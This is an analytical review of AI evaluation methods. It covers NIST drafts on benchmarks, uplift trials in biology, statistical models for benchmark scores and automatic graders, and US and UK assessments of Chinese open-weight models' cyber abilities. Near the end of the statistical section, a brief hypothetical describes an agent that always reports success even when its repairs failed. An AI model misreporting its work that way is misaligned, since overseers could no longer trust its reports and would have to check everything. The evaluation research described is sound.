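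The comparison reverses for tests of dangerous abilities. An attacker with ten attempts, the number the institutes allowed in 2024, would much prefer the second agent because it would solve almost all 100 tasks at least once. Repeated runs are useful in both cases, but the evaluator should summarise them differently, and consistency is a poor target when the concern is misuse.

The other difficulty is cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 attempts on Princeton's own leaderboard for agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000. That is less than $2 per attempt on average, but running everything five times would cost about $200,000. The cost of a complete run also varies enormously between benchmarks and exceeds $1,000 on some, so strictly requiring repeated runs would price smaller evaluators out of some tests. The Princeton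 researchers also call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that they used few benchmarks. There is still a strong case for recommending repeated runs, especially for agents that will work unsupervised. Evaluators with little money could repeat a random subset of tasks and disclose that they did so.

The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed known marking errors from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success. This finding is a useful addition to the advice on debugging.

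In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, asked NIST to widen the draft's scope. They wanted NIST to add discrimination testing to practice 1.1 for systems in areas such as housing, lending and employment. Under practice 1.2, they wanted evaluators to document whether their benchmarks can detect unequal results for different groups. They also asked for new benchmarks for these areas, multiple test methods and monitoring after deployment.

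NFHA had tried the draft while testing whether language models steer homebuyers towards different houses according to race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator could follow all nine practices carefully and never check for discrimination. NFHA's staff also found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates by reading the raw data, after automated scoring had missed them. They worried that the company behind the language model they used for grading might withdraw it, which would prevent others from repeating the test.

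Some of these requests fit the draft well. An ordinary automated benchmark can test for disparate treatment, where a system treats people differently because of their race or another protected characteristic. The evaluator sends a model the same request many times, changes only the buyer's race, and compares the recommendations. Disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral system has worse results for one group, is harder to test this way because it depends on who applies and what the landlord or bank does with the output. Monitoring after deployment is a different activity from benchmarking. The letter also repeatedly asks NIST to "require" things, which NIST can't do in voluntary guidance. But NIST could easily add a sentence to practice 1.1 asking evaluators to consider who could be harmed, and that might prompt some of them to run the test that NFHA had to design for itself.

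Another gap, which the Box Commons raised, is that the draft doesn't say how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. An insurer or regulator may rely on a score long after the company has updated the model.

NIST had apparently not finalised the draft by July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and still links to the initial version.

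NIST published a related draft, NIST AI 200-2, on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation puts a system through a set of "events", which produce data on the concepts it cares about. The method applies to many kinds of AI, not only language models, and focuses on effects in real use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. The framework's guidance on evaluation practice is mostly about which tests to combine. The agency in the example might use it to plan a benchmark, a month's trial with its programmers and a survey of the staff who use the software, and then turn to AI 800-2 for the benchmark.

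### Measuring what people can do with a model

When CAISI released AI 800-2, it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026, since renamed CAISSI, it published NIST SP 2400-801, a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance (uplift). It set a comment deadline of 22 February 2027.

Uplift studies are usually randomised controlled trials, like those that test drugs. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies about the difficulties at each stage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework of four kinds of validity from social science. In an uplift study, they concern whether the sample is big enough to support the statistics, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the task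 measures the right ability, and whether the result holds for other people and settings. The paper adds a fifth principle about transparency and repeatability.

An uplift study that compares AI users with people who have only the internet measures what AI adds to ordinary search. Giving the comparison group last year's model instead shows what the new model adds, which is more relevant to a decision about releasing it. However, a developer could truthfully report a small uplift over an older model even if both models help a great deal. An internet-only condition has also become hard to enforce, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Organisers have to block these answers and check which tools participants used.

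Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. If participants could choose, the more technically confident ones might pick the AI group and do better for that reason. With small groups, organisers can first sort people by experience and then randomise within each level. They should also analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to. If AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points among those who use it, but a fifth of the AI group never opens it, the measured uplift is 12 points. This correctly measures the effect of offering people the tool, but underestimates its effect on committed users.

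Participants in an uplift study should resemble the people the evaluator is worried about. Students who volunteer may know more biology than a typical novice, and may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive. Experts might gain less than novices because they don't need basic explanations, or more because they can spot a model's mistakes. A study that doesn't train its participants to use AI may measure their inexperience with chatbots. Paying participants for success can help motivate them, but it can't reproduce a real attacker's persistence.

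The choice of task involves a similar compromise. Writing a plan takes only hours, so organisers can recruit many participants, but a good plan is only part of carrying out an experiment. Laboratory work is more realistic, but it takes weeks and requires equipment and supervision. In either case, the organisers should define success before they begin. Otherwise they can look through a dozen measures afterwards and report the one that shows the biggest effect.

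Participants in an uplift study know whether they have an AI model, so organisers can't blind them as doctors do with a placebo. Knowing may change how hard they work. Organisers can and should blind the people who mark the results, because a marker who expects AI to help may be generous to the AI group. Written work is hard to disguise, since AI prose is often recognisable. A physical result, such as whether cells are alive after a week, depends less on the marker's judgement.

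### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 20% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and the organisers want to detect a rise to 35%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI makes no difference, and want an 80% chance (80% "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.35 and their average p = 0.275, a standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

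n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The top of the fraction is about 3.10 and the bottom is 0.0225, so the study needs about 138 people in each group, or 276 in all. If the organisers expect 15% to drop out, they should recruit about 163 per group.

Detecting smaller effects requires many more participants. To detect a rise half as large, from 20% to 27.5%, the study would need about 505 people in each group. Few laboratories could train and supervise a thousand novices, so studies of practical work usually can't detect modest effects. A finding of "no significant uplift" may therefore just mean that the study was small.

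### Two studies of novices in biology

Hong and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or only the internet while attempting a series of laboratory tasks. They registered their plan in advance and kept the investigators blind to the group assignments. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the full workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

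The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. By the formula above, a study of this size with a baseline of 6.6% has 80% power only if AI raises success to about 22%, more than three times the baseline. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a dramatic effect on the full workflow in mid-2025, but only weak evidence about smaller effects.

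UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found a much larger effect on written work. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because rises from 2% to 10% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

The two results are compatible. Language models are good at writing plans, so novices can leave much of the planning to them. But the models can't do the physical lab work, or notice that a novice has contaminated a sample unless the novice describes it well. A government might overestimate the danger from novices if it saw only the planning study, or miss a real change in what they can work out on paper if it saw only the laboratory study.

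### When the models change

Both studies describe models that newer ones have since surpassed. Organisers need months to recruit participants, run a laboratory trial and analyse it, and developers may release several better models in that time. A finding of little uplift therefore goes out of date quickly, because the next model may help more. A finding of large uplift lasts longer, because a more capable model will probably help novices at least as much, unless its developer has added safeguards that stop it from answering.

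Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners are developing standard libraries of tasks and keeping versioned copies of their test systems. A team could then repeat a study with a new model, knowing that the task hadn't changed. It should recruit a new comparison group each time, even though this doubles the number of people, because the internet changes and the old group's results may no longer show what people can do without the model. Between full trials, evaluators can run cheap benchmarks on each new model and repeat the human study when scores jump. This works only if the benchmark tracks uplift, which evaluators can check by comparing its scores with the results of earlier trials.

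## NIST's statistical model for benchmark scores

An evaluator who reports that a model scored 70% on a benchmark could be making either of two claims. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions that could have been included. The main practical lesson of the report, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, is that the same score needs a different error bar for each claim.

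### One score, two error bars

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and an evaluator runs a model on each one five times. The model always solves 100 of the questions and solves the other 100 on 40% of attempts, so it scores 70%.

If the claim is about these 200 questions and no others, the only uncertainty is luck in the runs. The questions that the model always solves contribute none. On each of the others, a single attempt has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of five attempts has a fifth of that, 0.048. The standard error of the score is

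√(100 × 0.048) / 200 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 68% to 72%.

If the 200 questions stand for a larger population, there is also luck in the draw, because another set might have had 90 easy questions or 110. The success rates of 100% and 40% each lie 0.3 from the average, which makes the variance between questions 0.3² = 0.09. Luck in the runs adds 0.024 (half of 0.048, since only half the questions vary from run to run). The standard error is now

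√((0.09 + 0.024) / 200) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points, and the interval runs from about 65% to 75%. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 separate questions would get 1.4 points, which is too wide for the first claim and too narrow for the second.

With unlimited runs, the standard error would fall to zero for benchmark accuracy but only to 2.1 points for generalized accuracy. Getting below 2.1 points requires new questions, which take an expert's time as well as computing.

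Whether to use benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy depends on the decision the result will inform. An agency that wants an AI agent to fix the 50 security flaws on its own list needs benchmark accuracy, while a minister who wants to know how much laboratory biology a model understands needs generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, lets evaluators choose but asks them to state which one they mean.

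### The mixed model

Evaluators can estimate either kind of accuracy with averages. For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that other fields have used for a long time and AI evaluators mostly haven't. A basic version looks like this:

log(p_mq / (1 − p_mq)) = a_m − d_q + u_mq

d_q ~ Normal(0, σ_d²), u_mq ~ Normal(0, σ_u²)

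Here p_mq is the probability that language model m answers question q correctly on one attempt. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The term a_m is the language model's ability, and d_q is the question's difficulty. The term u_mq covers any effect specific to that pairing of language model and question, such as a chemistry question that suits one language model. The variance σ_d² measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and σ_u² measures how large the pairing effects are.

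The equation is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed numbers to estimate, but treats difficulties and pairing effects as random draws from a bell curve. The random draws represent the possibility that the benchmark could have contained other questions.

If u_mq is ignored, a language model with an ability of 1 has log-odds of 1 on a question of average difficulty (d = 0), so it succeeds 73% of the time. It succeeds 27% of the time on a hard question (d = 2) and 95% of the time on an easy one (d = −2). To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages these probabilities over the whole bell curve of difficulties. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 65%, so using the 73% for an average question would overstate the model's generalized accuracy.

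The estimated abilities also put language models on a common scale, and CAISI uses an ability scale in its assessments of Chinese models.

### What 22 language models showed

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, which they accessed through the developers' interfaces. They used three public benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite covers general knowledge in several languages.

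On GPQA-Diamond, every method gave similar scores, but the intervals differed. The simplest method averages the scores over the questions and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. For benchmark accuracy, this produced intervals much wider than necessary, because it allows for random variation in which questions are sampled, while benchmark accuracy concerns only the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three. Averaging several runs of each question gave narrower intervals, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. The GLMM's extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data.

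NIST also points out that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. To see how this can happen in the 200-question example, suppose a rival always solves the 100 questions that the first model finds hard, and solves the other 100 on 48% of attempts. The rival scores 74%, and its 4-point lead has a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points on these exact questions. But the two models do well on different questions, and a new draw could easily contain more of those that suit the first model. For the wider population of questions, the interval runs from about −4 to 12 points, so the evaluator can't say which model is better.

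NIST estimated how difficult each question was for the 22 models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, but the difficulty labels supplied by the question writers bore little relation to the estimates. Questions labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had about the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that people and language models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, a high score on the "expert" questions is poor evidence of expert ability. Difficulty labels were more informative in the 2024 joint tests, where models did far worse on the hacking challenges that UK experts had graded as apprentice level than on those for technical non-experts.

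The GLMM can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about a small table of penguins and one about whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent across runs of the same question on the penguin task than on the logic task, but their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money left over should therefore write more penguin questions, but may do better to rerun the existing logic questions.

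### HiBayES

UK AISI had published a similar approach nine months earlier. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software package that also models the log-odds of success, but with more levels. It groups attempts by question, questions by subdomain (such as one set of coding problems), and subdomains by domain (such as coding).

The package uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each group towards the average of related groups, and pulls harder when the group has little data. Suppose related groups average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them. A model that gets 9 of 10 questions right in a new group would get an estimate of about 74%, while one that gets 225 of 250 right would get about 87%. (For simplicity, this calculation works directly in percentages.) Pooling helps evaluators avoid making too much of a lucky result, but it can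 also hide a real strength that shows up in only a few expensive tasks.

HiBayES is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a distribution of plausible values and the software updates it with the results. The output is a range that contains, say, 95% of the updated distribution. This approach suits safety policies that depend on a threshold. If a policy takes effect at 25%, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are practically the same evidence, so it makes more sense to estimate the probability that the model's true rate exceeds 25%.

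In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, so its raw average over all the questions is about 78%. HiBayES instead puts overall performance halfway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues consider the raw average an overestimate, but that depends on how much weight each domain should get. Someone who will use the model almost entirely for reasoning might prefer the raw average.

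NIST concludes that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is hard to defend, since an interval can be wide simply because the evaluator ran few tests. A range of 30% to 80% contains a range of 50% to 55%, but that doesn't show that the models are equally good. The evaluator should calculate the distribution of the difference between the models' performance and check whether it lies close to zero.

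The hierarchical approach itself has better support. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares it with three alternatives on an agent benchmark and finds it the most stable. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results.

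### Checking the automatic marker

All these calculations assume the marks are correct. Suppose an automatic marker accepts every right answer but passes one wrong answer in five. A true score of 70% would then be measured as 76%, and in the 200-question example the interval for benchmark accuracy would be about 74% to 78%. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on a language model's raw marks as part of the status quo in AI evaluation.

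UK AISI's answer is to include the marker in the statistical model. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, have people and automated graders mark the same answers, and then estimate

φ = β₀ + β_grader + β_model + β_grader,model

where φ is the underlying quality that a grader assigns to an answer. The first term is the overall average, β_grader is how generous the grader is, and β_model is how good the language model's answers are. The last term shows whether a grader favours a particular model, such as one from its own developer. For marks from 1 to 10, the method also estimates nine cut points that divide φ into ten bands, because the step from 3 to 4 may be larger than the step from 8 to 9. Evaluators can add terms for the length of an answer, or for individual questions.

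Separating a grader's consistent severity from its random error is more informative than a single measure of agreement. If a grader consistently gives two marks fewer than a human expert, measured agreement will be very low, yet the two may rank every answer in the same order. Dubois and colleagues simulated a case like this and found that agreement between graders was worse than chance but rose substantially once they removed each grader's general severity. An evaluator can correct for consistent severity but needs a better grader if the marking is random.

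All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the method works but don't measure how biased real graders are. The method also treats human marks as close to the truth. This is reasonable for a history essay, but less so for a long cyberattack transcript, where a tired expert may miss a step.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces UK AISI's third tool, optstop, which works with Inspect and saves computing time by ending parts of a test early. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* gives two reasons for the tool: some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and cutting every test short to save money can make a model look weaker than it is.

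An ordinary evaluation runs every question the same number of times. Optstop recalculates its estimates as results arrive. It stops repeating a question once its estimate of the success rate on that question is precise enough, and stops the whole group of questions once its estimate of the overall rate is precise enough. By default, the group estimate is precise enough when its 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. Optstop can also stop if more data would barely narrow the interval. Otherwise the test runs to its planned end.

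Stopping a test early is dangerous when success is rare. A model that succeeds at an attack in 1% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and one success may be all that matters to a government. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the test continues until the interval is less than 1 percentage point wide.

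Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings with about 2,000 planned attempts each. Every test ran in full while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and scores from the shortened tests differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Savings were smallest for middling scores, and would also be smaller for tests with fewer planned repeats. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately.

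These results justify using optstop for routine comparisons, but tests for dangerous abilities need more care. In some settings the tool stopped after 54 to 142 attempts on a benchmark of 200 questions, so it never tried some of them. This matters little if the untried questions resemble the others, but the test could miss a dangerous ability if one of them is the only attack the model can carry out.

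The intervals may also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass/fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited data. The distinction in AI 800-3 between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy suggests another possible cause. The software averages over the questions it has run, which gives benchmark accuracy for those questions, while Pilditch describes the target as the success rate of the population. In the 200-question example, the 97% interval is just under 5 points wide for benchmark accuracy, which is narrow enough to stop testing, but more than 10 points wide for generalized accuracy.

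### Are the questions a sample of anything?

Generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark is a random draw from a population of similar questions. Few benchmarks are made this way. Developers usually write questions that seem interesting, that a computer can mark and that current models find hard, and they stop when the budget runs out. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language teaching, acknowledges this by calling its population "hypothetical".

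The population is best read as the questions that the same people might have written in the same way. On this reading, generalized accuracy shows a government how much the score depends on which questions the writers happened to think of. That is useful, but it does not show whether those writers would have thought of the tasks that a real attacker faces. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about real tasks could list them first and then sample from the list, which would at least define the population.

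The questions also have to be independent of one another. Llewellyn and Gray note in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that this assumption often fails. If the 200 questions were based on 40 passages, with five questions each, and results within a passage had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 2.4 points to about 3.5. In simulations from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the correct standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one calculated without accounting for such clusters.

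### When the statistical model is wrong

A GLMM gives narrower intervals than an average because it assumes more, so it can also go wrong in more ways. Mandujano Reyes reports one such mistake in a comparison of six small models on 1,497 shared questions. The first attempt included a random term for each subject but none for each question, so it did not account for all six models answering the same questions. As a result, the standard error of the differences was 1.57 points instead of 1.30. This overstated the uncertainty, but leaving out a different term could understate it.

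A standard statistical model, which assumes that success rates form a single hump, can also fit the data badly. Luettgau and colleagues ran several AI models ten times on each task in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time, so they let each task have its own success rate, drawn from a more flexible distribution (a "Beta-Binomial" model). In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also got a much better fit with a Beta-Binomial model on a mathematics test and an agent benchmark. The 200-question example has the same problem, because its difficulties form two separate clumps, which a bell curve describes poorly.

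The equation above assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) lets this vary, which can reduce the influence of questions with a wrong answer key, since strong models may do no better on them than weak ones. Contamination is harder to deal with, because if a model has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, most of the resulting gain will be included in the GLMM's estimate of its ability.

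NIST acknowledges that GLMMs need more assumptions, but says they also offer ways to check some of those assumptions. A sensible precaution is to publish the simple average and its interval next to the GLMM's result. For generalized accuracy, the two scores should be close. If they aren't, readers should trust neither until the evaluator has found out why.

Even a well-specified statistical model can precisely estimate the wrong quantity. Accuracy doesn't measure reliability, as the researchers at Princeton University told NIST, and *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) argues that it also doesn't show whether anyone can catch the errors. Suppose two agents each repair 95% of flaws correctly, but the first reports every failed repair and the second always reports success. Their scores could have identical error bars, but an agency would have to check every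 repair the second agent made.

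## American assessments of Chinese open-weight models

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results. CAISI has published six of these assessments since September 2025, and it continued publishing them after it halted its other public reports in June 2026.

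### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

The first assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed at a similar level to DeepSeek's but cost 35% less on average to use. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

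In December 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's scores in those two areas were more mixed than its judgment. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, but Kimi led by 50.5% to 36.7% on CVE-Bench, the other cyber benchmark. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of contest mathematics problems.

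The following May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. This time DeepSeek beat the closest American model on cost in five of seven benchmarks.

Two assessments followed in July, one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and one of Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot had released the weights, and the hosting setup limited them to a few cyber tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models. It never built an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

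Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September. In early December, that was still the latest assessment of a Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI's work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai says on its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that cyber ability grew faster than it expected during further training. So a developer can make an assessment out of date without training a new model from scratch.

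### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

The GLM-5.2 assessment shows CAISI's method in the most detail. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later and published it on 17 July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long, and its appendices describe the benchmarks and settings. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve customers the same one, and it followed Z.ai's recommended settings. To check for faults, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test.

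CAISI also kept its private questions from Z.ai by running the model itself. It queried the American models through online interfaces, so their developers could have logged the questions. If a developer trained on them, its later models would score too high and Chinese models would seem further behind. There is no sign that this happened, but it could bias the comparison only in favor of American models.

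CAISI used nine capability benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, that contains a known flaw. It also receives the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CTF-Archive has 285 hacking challenges. In PortBench, the only one of the nine that CAISI has kept private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. SWE-Bench Verified uses real bugs from public software projects. The other five cover science and contest mathematics.

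| Benchmark (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
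| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The three mathematics benchmarks at the bottom hardly distinguish the models, since every score is at least 95%. Almost all of the American lead is in cyber and software engineering. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, although it did no better than DeepSeek V4 on PortBench.

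Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which tests rewriting whole programs. Contamination of the public coding benchmarks might explain the discrepancy, but GLM-5.2 may also be worse at rewriting programs than at fixing bugs.

CAISI gave every model the same budget on each agent benchmark, such as a million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench. Tokens that the model writes count in full. All tokens that it reads, including repeats, count at 2%, and new ones count at a further 23%. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which one million are new, would use 930,000 weighted tokens (300,000 + 400,000 + 230,000).

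Two models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. At the advertised prices in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only on tasks that DeepSeek sometimes solves, but on those tasks a comparison at equal cost would show a smaller gap between the two models.

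CAISI also switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the ability tests. The scores therefore show which country has the more capable models, but they don't measure what a criminal can do with the public versions today.

### The 400-point scale

CAISI combines the benchmarks into one ability score per model. It uses a simpler relative of the statistical model in AI 800-3. If a is the language model's ability and d the task's difficulty, both in points, the probability of success is

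p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

If a model's probability of success is p, its odds are p / (1 − p). Every additional 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a lead of 200 points multiplies them by √10, or 3.16. On a task that the weaker model solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 3.16 to 1 and it succeeds 3.16 / 4.16 = 76% of the time. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, the stronger one solves it 26% of the time.

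In CAISI's May assessment, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of about 200 points. On PortBench they scored 60% and 44%, a smaller difference than that gap might suggest. One reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the weaker model solves the easy half of the tasks 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A model with a 200-point lead would solve the easy half 97% of the time and the hard half 26% of the time, for an average of only 61%.

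The scale also depends on the assumption that a stronger model is stronger at everything, but DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, so Opus's lead in cyber, software and abstract reasoning put it ahead overall. Its 200-point lead would mislead someone choosing a model for mathematics.

### From points to months

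CAISI converts a gap in points into months by plotting each leading American model's ability against its release date and fitting a straight line. It then finds the date when the line reached the Chinese model's score. If the line rises by 40 points a month, a model 200 points below it is five months behind. If American progress speeds up to 80 points a month, the same gap equals two and a half months. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same or grows.

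A simpler method is to find the American model with the closest score and count the months between the two releases. The result then depends heavily on when companies happened to release their models. Suppose the best American model scored 900 in November and a new one scored 1,000 in February. A Chinese model released in June would be seven months behind if it scored 940, which is closer to the November model's score, but four months behind if it scored 960, which is closer to the February model's. Drawing a straight line between the two American models would instead give gaps of 5.8 and 5.2 months. The 95% interval for DeepSeek V4's score was 28 points either side, so a 20-point difference could easily be noise.

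The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's July benchmarks, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in cyber, putting it about six months behind overall and four in cyber. But CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weak subjects, from the July benchmarks, so the smaller overall gap doesn't show that China had caught up by two months since DeepSeek V4.

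In its own study that summer, UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 matched one released five months earlier. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

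UK AISI's figure conflicts less with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag than it seems, because the two differ in scope. CAISI's covers five subjects and one model, DeepSeek V4, while UK AISI's covers only cyber and includes the newer GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 also did badly in UK AISI's network attack test. It fell behind Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4's lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months. The only question both institutes asked was how good GLM-5.2 was at cyber tasks, and it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 both in CAISI's evaluation and on UK AISI's short tasks.

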